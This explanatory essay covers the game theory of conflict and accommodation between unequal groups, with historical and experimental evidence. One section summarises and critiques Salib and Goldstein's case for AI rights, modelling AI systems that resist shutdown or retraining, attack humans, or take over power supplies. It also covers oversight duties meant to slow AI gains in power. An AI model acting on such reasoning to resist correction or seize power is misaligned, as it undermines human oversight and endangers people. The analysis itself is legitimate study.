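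Courts provide some evidence for the model. A party that expects to lose office has a reason to want independent judges who will protect it afterwards. The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer argued in 1994 that this explains why American politicians mostly left judges alone, while Japan's Liberal Democrats, who governed without interruption from 1955 to 1993, kept control over judges' careers. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

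In the model, a ruling party cannot change its chance of staying in power, but real ruling parties often can. If taking everything would also pay for a larger army or allow the party to ban its rival, fear of losing power gives it a reason to take more.

### Why a declining group may strike first

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when both would do better to settle on the likely outcome and avoid the damage of war. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A rising party cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining one may attack while it can still win.

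Suppose two groups divide 10 units a year, and the winner of a war would take everything from then on. The stronger group has an 80% chance of winning this year, but the weaker group is growing, so from next year the stronger group's chance will be only 30%. War leaves each side worse off by the equivalent of 1 unit a year. Fighting now is worth 7 units a year to the stronger group and 1 to the weaker one, so both would prefer to divide the 10 units 7.5–2.5 forever.

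But from next year, the weaker group could get 6 a year by fighting, so it will not settle for less, which leaves the stronger group at most 4. Even if the weaker group gave up all 10 units this year, the stronger group would average no more than 4.6 with a discount factor of 0.9, because this year counts for only a tenth of the total. Attacking would give the stronger group 7, so it attacks. The weaker group would promise to go on accepting 2.5, but nothing would make it keep that promise.

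Peace would be possible if the shift were smaller. If the stronger group's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could still get up to 7 in later years, and full concessions this year would bring its average to 7.3. Peace would also be possible under the original shift if each side lost 3 from fighting instead of 1, because attacking now would be worth 5 to the stronger group, while peace could be worth up to 6.4.

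Thucydides thought Sparta went to war with Athens because it feared the growth of Athenian power. Some historians say Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared the growth of Russian power. Both explanations are contested, and two wars are too few to show how often a declining power chooses to fight.

The same fear of losing rank can therefore lead to sharing or to war. Parties that take turns in power will each need the other's restraint again, and in Dixit and colleagues' model, taking everything does not affect who rules next. When power shifts in only one direction, the rising group may never need its rival's goodwill, and a war might stop its rise. A weaker group is in most danger when it is catching up quickly but still weak enough to be defeated with little loss.

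A rising group can reduce the danger by making its promises harder to break. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite extended the vote because the poor would not have believed a mere promise of payments. In South Africa, the rising majority had to make its promises believable to the white minority government, which agreed to hold an election in 1994 that it was certain to lose. The interim constitution entitled any party with a fifth of the seats to a deputy president for up to five years, protected property, and created a constitutional court. Sanctions and unrest had also made white rule harder to maintain, so we cannot tell how much these guarantees mattered.

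### The middle ground around the Great Lakes

In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White studied the Great Lakes region of North America from 1650 to 1815. Many of the Algonquian-speaking peoples there were refugees from Iroquois attacks. The French wanted furs and allies against the British, but they were few and far from home. The Algonquians wanted European goods and someone to settle quarrels between their villages. For most of this period, neither side could command the other.

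White argues that the French and the Algonquians developed a shared set of customs, partly by misunderstanding each other. Each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it believed the other valued. Algonquian leaders called the French governor their father, for example. The French thought fathers gave orders, while the Algonquians expected a father to be generous and not to force his children to do anything. To keep his allies, the governor had to give presents and mediate disputes.

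Killings were a harder problem. The French expected to execute a murderer, whereas Algonquians usually expected his relatives to compensate the victim's family with gifts or captives. In one compromise, the killer's people handed him over and the French pardoned him. The French could say that he had submitted to their justice, and his people got him back alive.

After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, thought his lead over the Algonquian peoples around the Great Lakes was secure. He treated them as a defeated people and saw no further need to buy their friendship, so he cut back their presents and restricted their supply of gunpowder. In 1763, Native fighters captured eight British forts in an uprising that became known as Pontiac's War. After the uprising proved Amherst wrong, the British went back to giving presents and mediating.

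An alliance of Native peoples killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle in 1791, but lost at Fallen Timbers in 1794 and gave up most of Ohio the next year. Rivalry between Britain and the United States still gave Native peoples some room to bargain, until Britain abandoned them at the end of the War of 1812. By then, the United States had more than 8 million people, and its population was doubling about every 25 years. Americans had little reason to expect that they would ever need mercy from the peoples they were displacing. In White's account, the middle ground ended because those peoples could no longer force Americans to compromise.

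The balance of power is one of several possible explanations. The French wanted furs and needed Native hunters and traders to get them, while American settlers wanted the land. This difference might have ended the accommodation even if the balance had changed more slowly. Competition between empires may also have mattered more than the balance between Europeans and Algonquians, since the Algonquians' position worsened each time a European rival withdrew. Amherst's failure is the best evidence for White's view, because British policy reversed within a few years while British interests in the region changed much less.

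Other historians doubt that the two sides were evenly matched. Michael McDonnell argues in *Masters of Empire* (2015) that the Odawa, who lived where Lakes Huron and Michigan meet, were more powerful than the French for much of the period and made the French adapt to them. If so, French politeness is poor evidence of how a stronger group behaves. The accommodation also did not protect everyone. In 1730, the French and their Native allies killed hundreds of Fox people, who had resisted the alliance, and enslaved many of the survivors.

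### Trading with a rising AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply game theory to a rising group that people would create themselves. They argue that humans should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. These rights are meant to protect people, whether or not AI systems can suffer. The proposal concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and that would have some chance of winning a war against us, but could not win without heavy losses.

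Under current law, an AI system with its own goals is its owner's property. The owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, because the owner loses whatever time it spends on those goals. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and it may expect the police and the army to side with the owner. The owner keeps the benefit of shutting it down, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either try to disempower the other permanently or leave it alone.

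| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A right not to be deleted could work only if humans kept more than 3,000 and the AIs got more than 1,000. For example, humans could still make the AIs work for them but treat them a little better, so that humans got 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs would obey, because rebellion would bring them only 1,000. If a one-sided victory were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would meet both conditions. Treating the AIs better also leaves humans with less, so the AIs would expect humans to break the promise eventually. They would trust it even less if humans feared that AIs were growing stronger and thought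 it safer to attack early.

Contracts might work better because both sides gain from them. A treaty not to fight would be useless, since no court would survive the fighting to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as an hour of computing power for help with a vaccine. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent at the start.

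Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were necessary. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. With a discount factor of *d* per exchange, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. The more often the parties trade, the less patient they need to be. At 1,000 exchanges a year, the yearly discount factor needs to be only about 0.55, but at 100 a year it needs to be about 0.94.

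Even with trade, attacking is rational if the other side is going to attack. An AI that trades with humans who attack gets nothing, while one that fights back gets 1,000. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 in total, each side will attack if it thinks the other is more than 9% likely to. If trade is worth 20,000, that threshold rises to about 94%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. By giving up profits they could have taken by force, humans would credibly show that they intend to cooperate.

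The most serious objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become much stronger. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts, by creating new wealth, avoid the temptation to strike a rising rival early. That holds only if humans expect trade to last. If humans think that AIs will be able to take over after 1,000 exchanges, and will then do so, peace is worth 3,000 to humans and a surprise attack is worth 5,000. An AI may sincerely intend to keep trading but be unable to prove that it will do so once it no longer needs the trade. This is Fearon's commitment problem. Larger gains from trade can outweigh it but do not remove it.

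Salib and Goldstein propose duties to go with the rights. AIs could not buy weapons. They would need human oversight to improve their own abilities, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private. Humans could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips, so that an AI would gain less from victory. These measures would help mainly by slowing the shift in power, which makes an early attack less tempting. Fines and lawsuits would stop working once an AI no longer had to obey the courts.

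In the model, rights can at worst postpone a conflict, because without them both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that postponement could be disastrous if it gave an AI time to become unbeatable, but they expect rights to reduce the danger overall. This conclusion depends on the payoffs in their original game. If a one-sided victory were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, the two sides could leave each other alone in equilibrium even without rights. Rights would then do less to prevent conflict and might still help the AI gain power.

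Humans also have to keep offering something that AIs find worth buying. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as it can. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its machines so that it can save its computing power for mathematics. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it does better to take over the power supply and let them starve. The argument therefore has the same weakness as the general case for trade with a far better producer.

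The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. These results mostly concern groups that could not easily have eliminated each other. Around the Great Lakes, more than a century of fur trading did not protect Native peoples from a neighbour that preferred to have their land.

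Without legal change, humans and AIs might never start trading voluntarily, though some critics might expect the large gains from trade to be enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that judges will not enforce an AI's contracts while the law calls it property, and that companies are unlikely to give their older systems bank accounts unless they have to. A company could also lose by giving up control of its AI even if humanity as a whole gained.

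Others worry that humans could not take such rights back. Salib and Goldstein think humans could, since people would quickly unite against AIs after a failed takeover or another frightening event. This may reassure humans, but it gives AIs a reason to doubt that their rights will last. A peaceful AI might lose its property because a different AI had attacked someone, and if it expected this, it would have less reason to stay peaceful.

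## Conflict between equals compared with conflict between unequals

The Athenian envoys at Melos thought that questions of right arise only between equals, and Nietzsche thought that justice began with settlements between equals. If they were right, groups of similar capability should treat each other better than unequal groups do. But "better" could mean fewer wars, fairer terms or mutual recognition of rights, and two groups can have one of these without the others. Hobbes, for example, thought that equality led people to war before they came to agree.

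### The paradox of power

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that the poorer side in a struggle often gains on the richer side, because the poorer side has more reason to fight hard.

In his model, two sides divide their resources between production and fighting. In the simplest case, everything they produce goes into one pool, and each side's share of the pool equals its share of the fighting.

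Call the two fighting efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂. One more unit of fighting by the first side removes a unit from the pool, of which that side would have received *F*₁/(*F*₁ + *F*₂). It also raises that side's share by *F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂)². The first side stops adding to its effort when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

*F*₂ × pool = *F*₁ × (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

The same reasoning for the second side gives

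*F*₁ × pool = *F*₂ × (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

Both equations hold only if *F*₁ and *F*₂ are equal and the pool equals the total spent on fighting. So half of all resources go into fighting, each side supplies half of that, and they split the pool equally. Neither side's wealth appears in the equations. The richer side has more left to produce with, and half of what it produces goes to its rival.

To fight this hard, each side needs a quarter of the combined resources. The poorer side has that much unless the richer side has more than three times its resources. Beyond that point, the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting, and the richer side needs less effort than it would against an equal.

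| Resources | Spent on fighting | Left to divide | Final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 150 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 180 and 20 | 43.2 and 20 | 136.8 | 93.5 and 43.2 |
| 198 and 2 | 18 and 2 | 180 | 162 and 18 |

Two equal sides get the same terms in this model, but fighting leaves each with half of what it would have had if neither had fought. When one side has 99 times as much as the other, fighting uses up only a tenth of all resources. In a related model, Wittenberg (2022, *Predatory equilibria*) also found many of the worst outcomes where the players were fairly evenly matched and theft was very successful. In some of those cases the economy could collapse.

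The poorer side's gains depend on having resources to spare for fighting. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* specifies that the model counts only resources beyond what each side needs to survive. If two groups have 150 and 50 but each needs 40 to live, they can spend only 110 and 10 on fighting, so a ratio of three to one becomes eleven to one.

Being more productive can also be a disadvantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a side's share can fall as its productivity rises, because it then gives up more output for each unit of resources it puts into fighting. If both sides have 100 units but the first produces four times as much with each one, the second puts twice as many units into fighting and takes two thirds of their combined output.

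This may describe quarrels within a group better than wars between groups. In the model in *The paradox of power revisited*, less productive people do well in struggles within their own group, but more productive groups raise resources for war more easily and usually defeat less productive ones.

### More decisive weapons

In the model so far, a side that fights twice as hard as its rival gets two thirds of the pool. Hirshleifer allowed for more decisive fighting by raising each side's effort to a power *m*, so that the first side's share is *F*₁ᵐ/(*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ). When *m* is 2, fighting twice as hard brings four fifths of the pool, and when *m* is 4 it brings about 94%.

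The poorer side can then match its rival only if it has at least *m*/(*m* + 2) of its rival's resources, which is a third when *m* is 1 and half when *m* is 2. More decisive weapons also lead to more waste, because equal sides each spend *m*/(*m* + 1) of their resources on fighting, a share that rises with *m*. Here is what happens when one side has 150 units of resources and the other has 50.

| *m* | Spent on fighting | Final incomes |
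|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 2 | 64.4 and 50 | 53.4 and 32.2 |
| 4 | 69.2 and 50 | 63.5 and 17.3 |

The richer side starts with three times as much as the poorer one. This ratio still falls to 1.7 when *m* is 2, but it rises to 3.7 when *m* is 4.

Decisiveness also affects which side wants to start a fight. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes a fight in which both sides stake everything they own. If one side has 150 and the other has 50, the richer side can expect to end up with 180 when *m* is 2, so it gains by fighting. When *m* is one half, it can expect only 127, so the poorer side has the reason to attack.

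In all these examples, both sides have equally good weapons. Suppose instead that both have 100 units, but each unit the stronger side spends on fighting counts as nine of the weaker side's. In equilibrium, the stronger side spends 25 on fighting, the weaker side spends 75, and the stronger takes three quarters of the pool. If each unit counts as a hundred, the stronger side spends only 9 and takes 91%. The paradox therefore protects a group that is poor much better than one whose weapons are out of date. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer accepted that the stronger side does not always win, but thought that it usually does.

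A weaker country may still do well if the prize is small relative to its resources. *Contest Models of War* describes a model in which two countries fight over something that belongs to neither. If the prize is worth 100, each country spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, whether the richer one has 30 or 30,000, because spending more would not be worthwhile. This holds as long as the poorer country has at least a quarter of the prize's value. If it has only 9, the richer country spends 21 and has a 70% chance of winning.

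### What people do in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Each person split an endowment between producing joint income with a partner and competing with that partner for a share of it. Their choices were much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to full cooperation, though they wasted somewhat less than the theory predicts. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and more in the sixteenth round than overall.

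*Anarchy in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) reports that a technology that favoured taking led participants to produce less. Under certain technologies, the gap between partners' incomes also became smaller than the gap between their endowments, as Hirshleifer had predicted. This is good evidence that people respond to these incentives as the model predicts. However, the experiment did not measure how often real groups face such incentives, and no participant could permanently conquer a partner.

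Other experiments suggest that people arm too much and fight too little. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, let pairs bargain over what they had produced, with a lottery for the whole amount if they failed to agree. Some pairs had 5 units each, and others had 7 and 3. Most people spent more on improving their lottery odds than the theory predicts, but many then compromised even when the lottery would have been more profitable.

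Inequality may also change what people think they deserve. In *Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?*, players with very unequal wealth made each other offers that the recipient could reject. At first they showed some concern for fairness, but over time the rich players became more selfish and the poor ones learned to put up with it. Experiments as well as bargaining theory therefore give some support to the idea that equality leads to fairer terms, although equals can still get stuck in an unfair convention.

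### Do equal states fight more often?

Some political scientists expect a balance of power to keep the peace, because neither side can count on winning. A. F. K. Organski thought war was most likely when power was balanced, because both sides could then believe they would win. He thought that a much weaker state would not dare to attack, and a much stronger one could get what it wanted without fighting.

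Animals fit Organski's view fairly well. *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017) notes that animals size each other up before a contest and usually fight only if they seem about equally strong. However, a slight imbalance may be worse than none. In a model from *Political games of attack and defence*, conflict is most intense when the attackers have about a third less than the defenders. Because they have less, they want what the defenders have, but they are still strong enough to have a chance of getting it.

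Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that the balance of power might make no difference to the likelihood of war, because the terms of peace can adjust to it. Suppose two groups are dividing 10 units, and in a war the winner would take all 10 but each side would lose 1 in the fighting. If they are evenly matched, each expects 4 from a war, so both prefer any division between 4–6 and 6–4 to fighting. If one has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 7 and the other expects 1, so both prefer any division between 7–3 and 9–1. The range of acceptable deals is 2 units wide in both cases.

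On this view, groups risk war when the division between them does not match the balance of power. If the group with an 80% chance of winning gets only 5 of the 10 units, it gains by fighting unless the other group concedes more. An equal division between unequal groups is therefore harder to maintain than an unequal one, unless something besides fear of war restrains the stronger group.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested his view in *The War Ledger* (1980) by comparing pairs of leading rival powers in successive periods from 1860. None of the four unequal pairs or the six pairs that stayed about equal went to war, but five of the ten pairs in which one rival was overtaking the other did. This suggests that the danger was shifting power rather than equality itself, as Fearon's argument would predict. But twenty cases are very few, particularly since one large war can involve several pairs.

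Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared all pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found that two states were less likely to go to war with each other if one had more than ten times the other's capability. He ranked the lack of such an advantage fifth among six conditions that made war more likely, well behind a shared border. David Singer, Bremer and John Stuckey had earlier found no consistent pattern among major powers, which fought less when power was evenly spread in the nineteenth century but more when it was evenly spread in the twentieth.

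Much of this research depends on an index that averages a state's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. It favours populous countries so strongly that by the 2000s it ranked China above the United States, whose armed forces were still far more powerful. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the usual ratio based on this index predicted who would win a dispute barely better than guessing. They applied machine learning to the same data and built a measure that did about ten times as well.

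A replication of an earlier study of an argument like Wittman's, using the new measure of power, found that conflict was most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangement was also much the stronger. The original study reached a different conclusion with the old index, so many other findings about equality and war may also depend on how researchers measured power.

The choice of which wars to count matters at least as much. The standard list of interstate wars includes only wars between recognised states. Before 1920, a country generally counted as a recognised state only if it had at least half a million people and both Britain and France had sent diplomats there. The list therefore excludes most wars of colonial conquest, including the one in which the battle of Omdurman was fought. Leaving them out makes very unequal relationships look more peaceful than they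 were.

Peace can also mean that the weaker side gave in. If Melos had agreed to pay tribute, the Athenians would have had no reason to besiege it, and the case would have counted as a success in a tally of wars. A very large gap in power probably does make war between recognised states somewhat less likely, but there is little evidence that equality does.

### Deference and autonomy

The political scientist Brantly Womack has studied how very unequal states live together, most fully in *Asymmetry and International Relationships* (2016). He starts from the difference in how much attention each state pays to the other. In 2024, Canada's exports to the United States equaled about a fifth of its economy, while American exports to Canada equaled little more than a hundredth of the American economy. Canadians therefore have to watch American policy closely, while most Americans can ignore Canada's.

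Womack thinks this causes typical mistakes on both sides. Officials in the larger country make separate, careless decisions, which people in the smaller one may interpret as a coordinated plan against them. When the smaller country protests or looks for allies, the larger one sees defiance and pushes harder. They can break this pattern if the smaller country shows deference, meaning that it acknowledges the difference in power, and the larger one respects its autonomy. The smaller country can safely show deference only if it does not expect the larger one to treat this as permission to take over.

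China and Vietnam are his main example. Ming China annexed Vietnam in 1407, and Vietnamese rebels drove its armies out twenty years later. Their leader, Lê Lợi, then sent tribute to the Ming court, which came to accept his rule. In 1979, China invaded again and withdrew within a month, but the border stayed hostile until the two governments restored normal relations in 1991. Neither war gave China lasting control of Vietnam.

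This history also suggests a limit to Womack's account. Vietnam had shown that conquering it would bring very heavy losses, so China may have respected its autonomy out of ordinary prudence, with Vietnam's deference making it easier for China to stop fighting without losing face. Womack himself stresses that larger states often cannot impose their will without unacceptable losses. Where they can, deference may not be enough to protect the smaller state, as when Athens besieged Melos despite the Melians' offer of friendship.

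### Five centuries of East Asian peace

The political scientist David Kang makes a stronger claim for hierarchy in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam between 1368 and 1841: the Ming invasion of Vietnam, and Japan's attempt to conquer Korea in the 1590s. In his view, these states rarely fought because they shared Confucian ideas and accepted that China ranked first. Korean and Vietnamese kings sent tribute, the Chinese emperor formally recognised their rule, and China mostly left them to govern themselves.

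In a 2019 article on Vietnamese records, Kang and his colleagues found that Vietnam's rulers worried much more about rebellions at home and about their southern and western neighbours than about China. They would probably have paid China more attention if they had expected it to attack. Their relative lack of concern is better evidence of a stable relationship than the rarity of wars alone, since fear can also keep rulers from going to war.

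The count of two wars is less impressive than it sounds. Four countries make only six pairs, and the only land borders were China's with Korea and Vietnam, so there were far fewer opportunities for war than in Europe. The count also leaves out two Manchu invasions of Korea, in 1627 and 1636, because the Manchus had not yet conquered China. The second invasion forced Korea to become a Manchu tributary. In 1788, China sent an army into Vietnam to restore a deposed dynasty, and the Vietnamese defeated it.

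Kang's critics point mainly to China's northern and western frontiers. Yuan-kang Wang argues in *Harmony and War* (2011) that Chinese dynasties tended to attack when strong and defend when weak, regardless of what Confucianism taught about force. The Ming fought the Mongols repeatedly. In the 1750s, the Qing destroyed the Dzungars, a people of the western steppe. Qing troops massacred many of them, and many others died of disease or fled. Kang replies that the nomads did not share the ideas that kept the peace among the other states. This would explain the difference, but it also means hierarchy protected only those who accepted its terms and had settled states.

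A state that deferred to China could still attack weaker neighbours. In 1471, Vietnam captured the capital of Champa, a kingdom to its south, and took much of Champa's territory. Both kingdoms sent tribute to China, but China did not send an army to save Champa.

Even favoured states sometimes faced harsh terms. In the early fifteenth century, the Ming court required Korea to send horses, as well as young women for the imperial palace. China's relations with its closest tributaries are therefore reasonable evidence that hierarchy can reduce war, but much weaker evidence that it leads to fair treatment. Trade and difficult terrain may have mattered as much as shared beliefs.

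### Recognition of rights

Equal strength does not by itself lead people to respect one another's property. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, ten people with equal endowments repeatedly chose whether to produce goods or steal them. The theory predicts that about three quarters will steal when there is no government, and the results were generally close to that. Several times in one session, everyone tried to steal, so there was nothing to take. When another participant could set how much time all producers had to spend on defence, stealing nearly disappeared, although defence still took up most of the producers' time.

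Equals can sometimes make peace without an authority. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) gave two people equal endowments and let the winner of each fight decide how much to take from the loser. If neither spent anything on fighting, both kept everything. Some pairs who met repeatedly reached lasting peace, often after a lot of fighting. To do so, they had to leave themselves open to attack and take nothing from a partner they had defeated. Durham and colleagues had earlier seen little lasting peace, perhaps because their game had no fully peaceful outcome.

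Japan's experience suggests that growing stronger can help a country gain recognition. Treaties it signed in 1858 put many foreigners in Japan under the law of their own consuls and limited Japan's taxes on imports. In 1894, after Japan had built a modern army and rewritten its laws on European models, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts there. We cannot easily tell how much the army mattered compared with the laws. Japan gained these rights even though it had denied them to Korea, which it forced in 1876 to accept consular courts for Japanese residents.

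Stronger countries may also recognise a weaker one because they need it. Britain and the United States gave up their legal privileges in China in 1943 to keep it as a wartime ally, even though Japan occupied much of the country and China was not their military equal.

Equals who recognise each other's rights do not necessarily extend those rights to anyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no African ruler had a seat, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid quarrels among themselves.

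Since 1945, the Charter of the United Nations has based relations between its members on their "sovereign equality", however much they differ in power. Very few recognised states have disappeared through conquest since then. Nuclear weapons, trade and American power may have contributed to this along with the legal rule, but equal capability cannot explain why Luxembourg is safe from France. The rule does much less for a people without a state, such as the Kurds, who have no seat at the United Nations although they outnumber Luxembourg's population dozens of times over.
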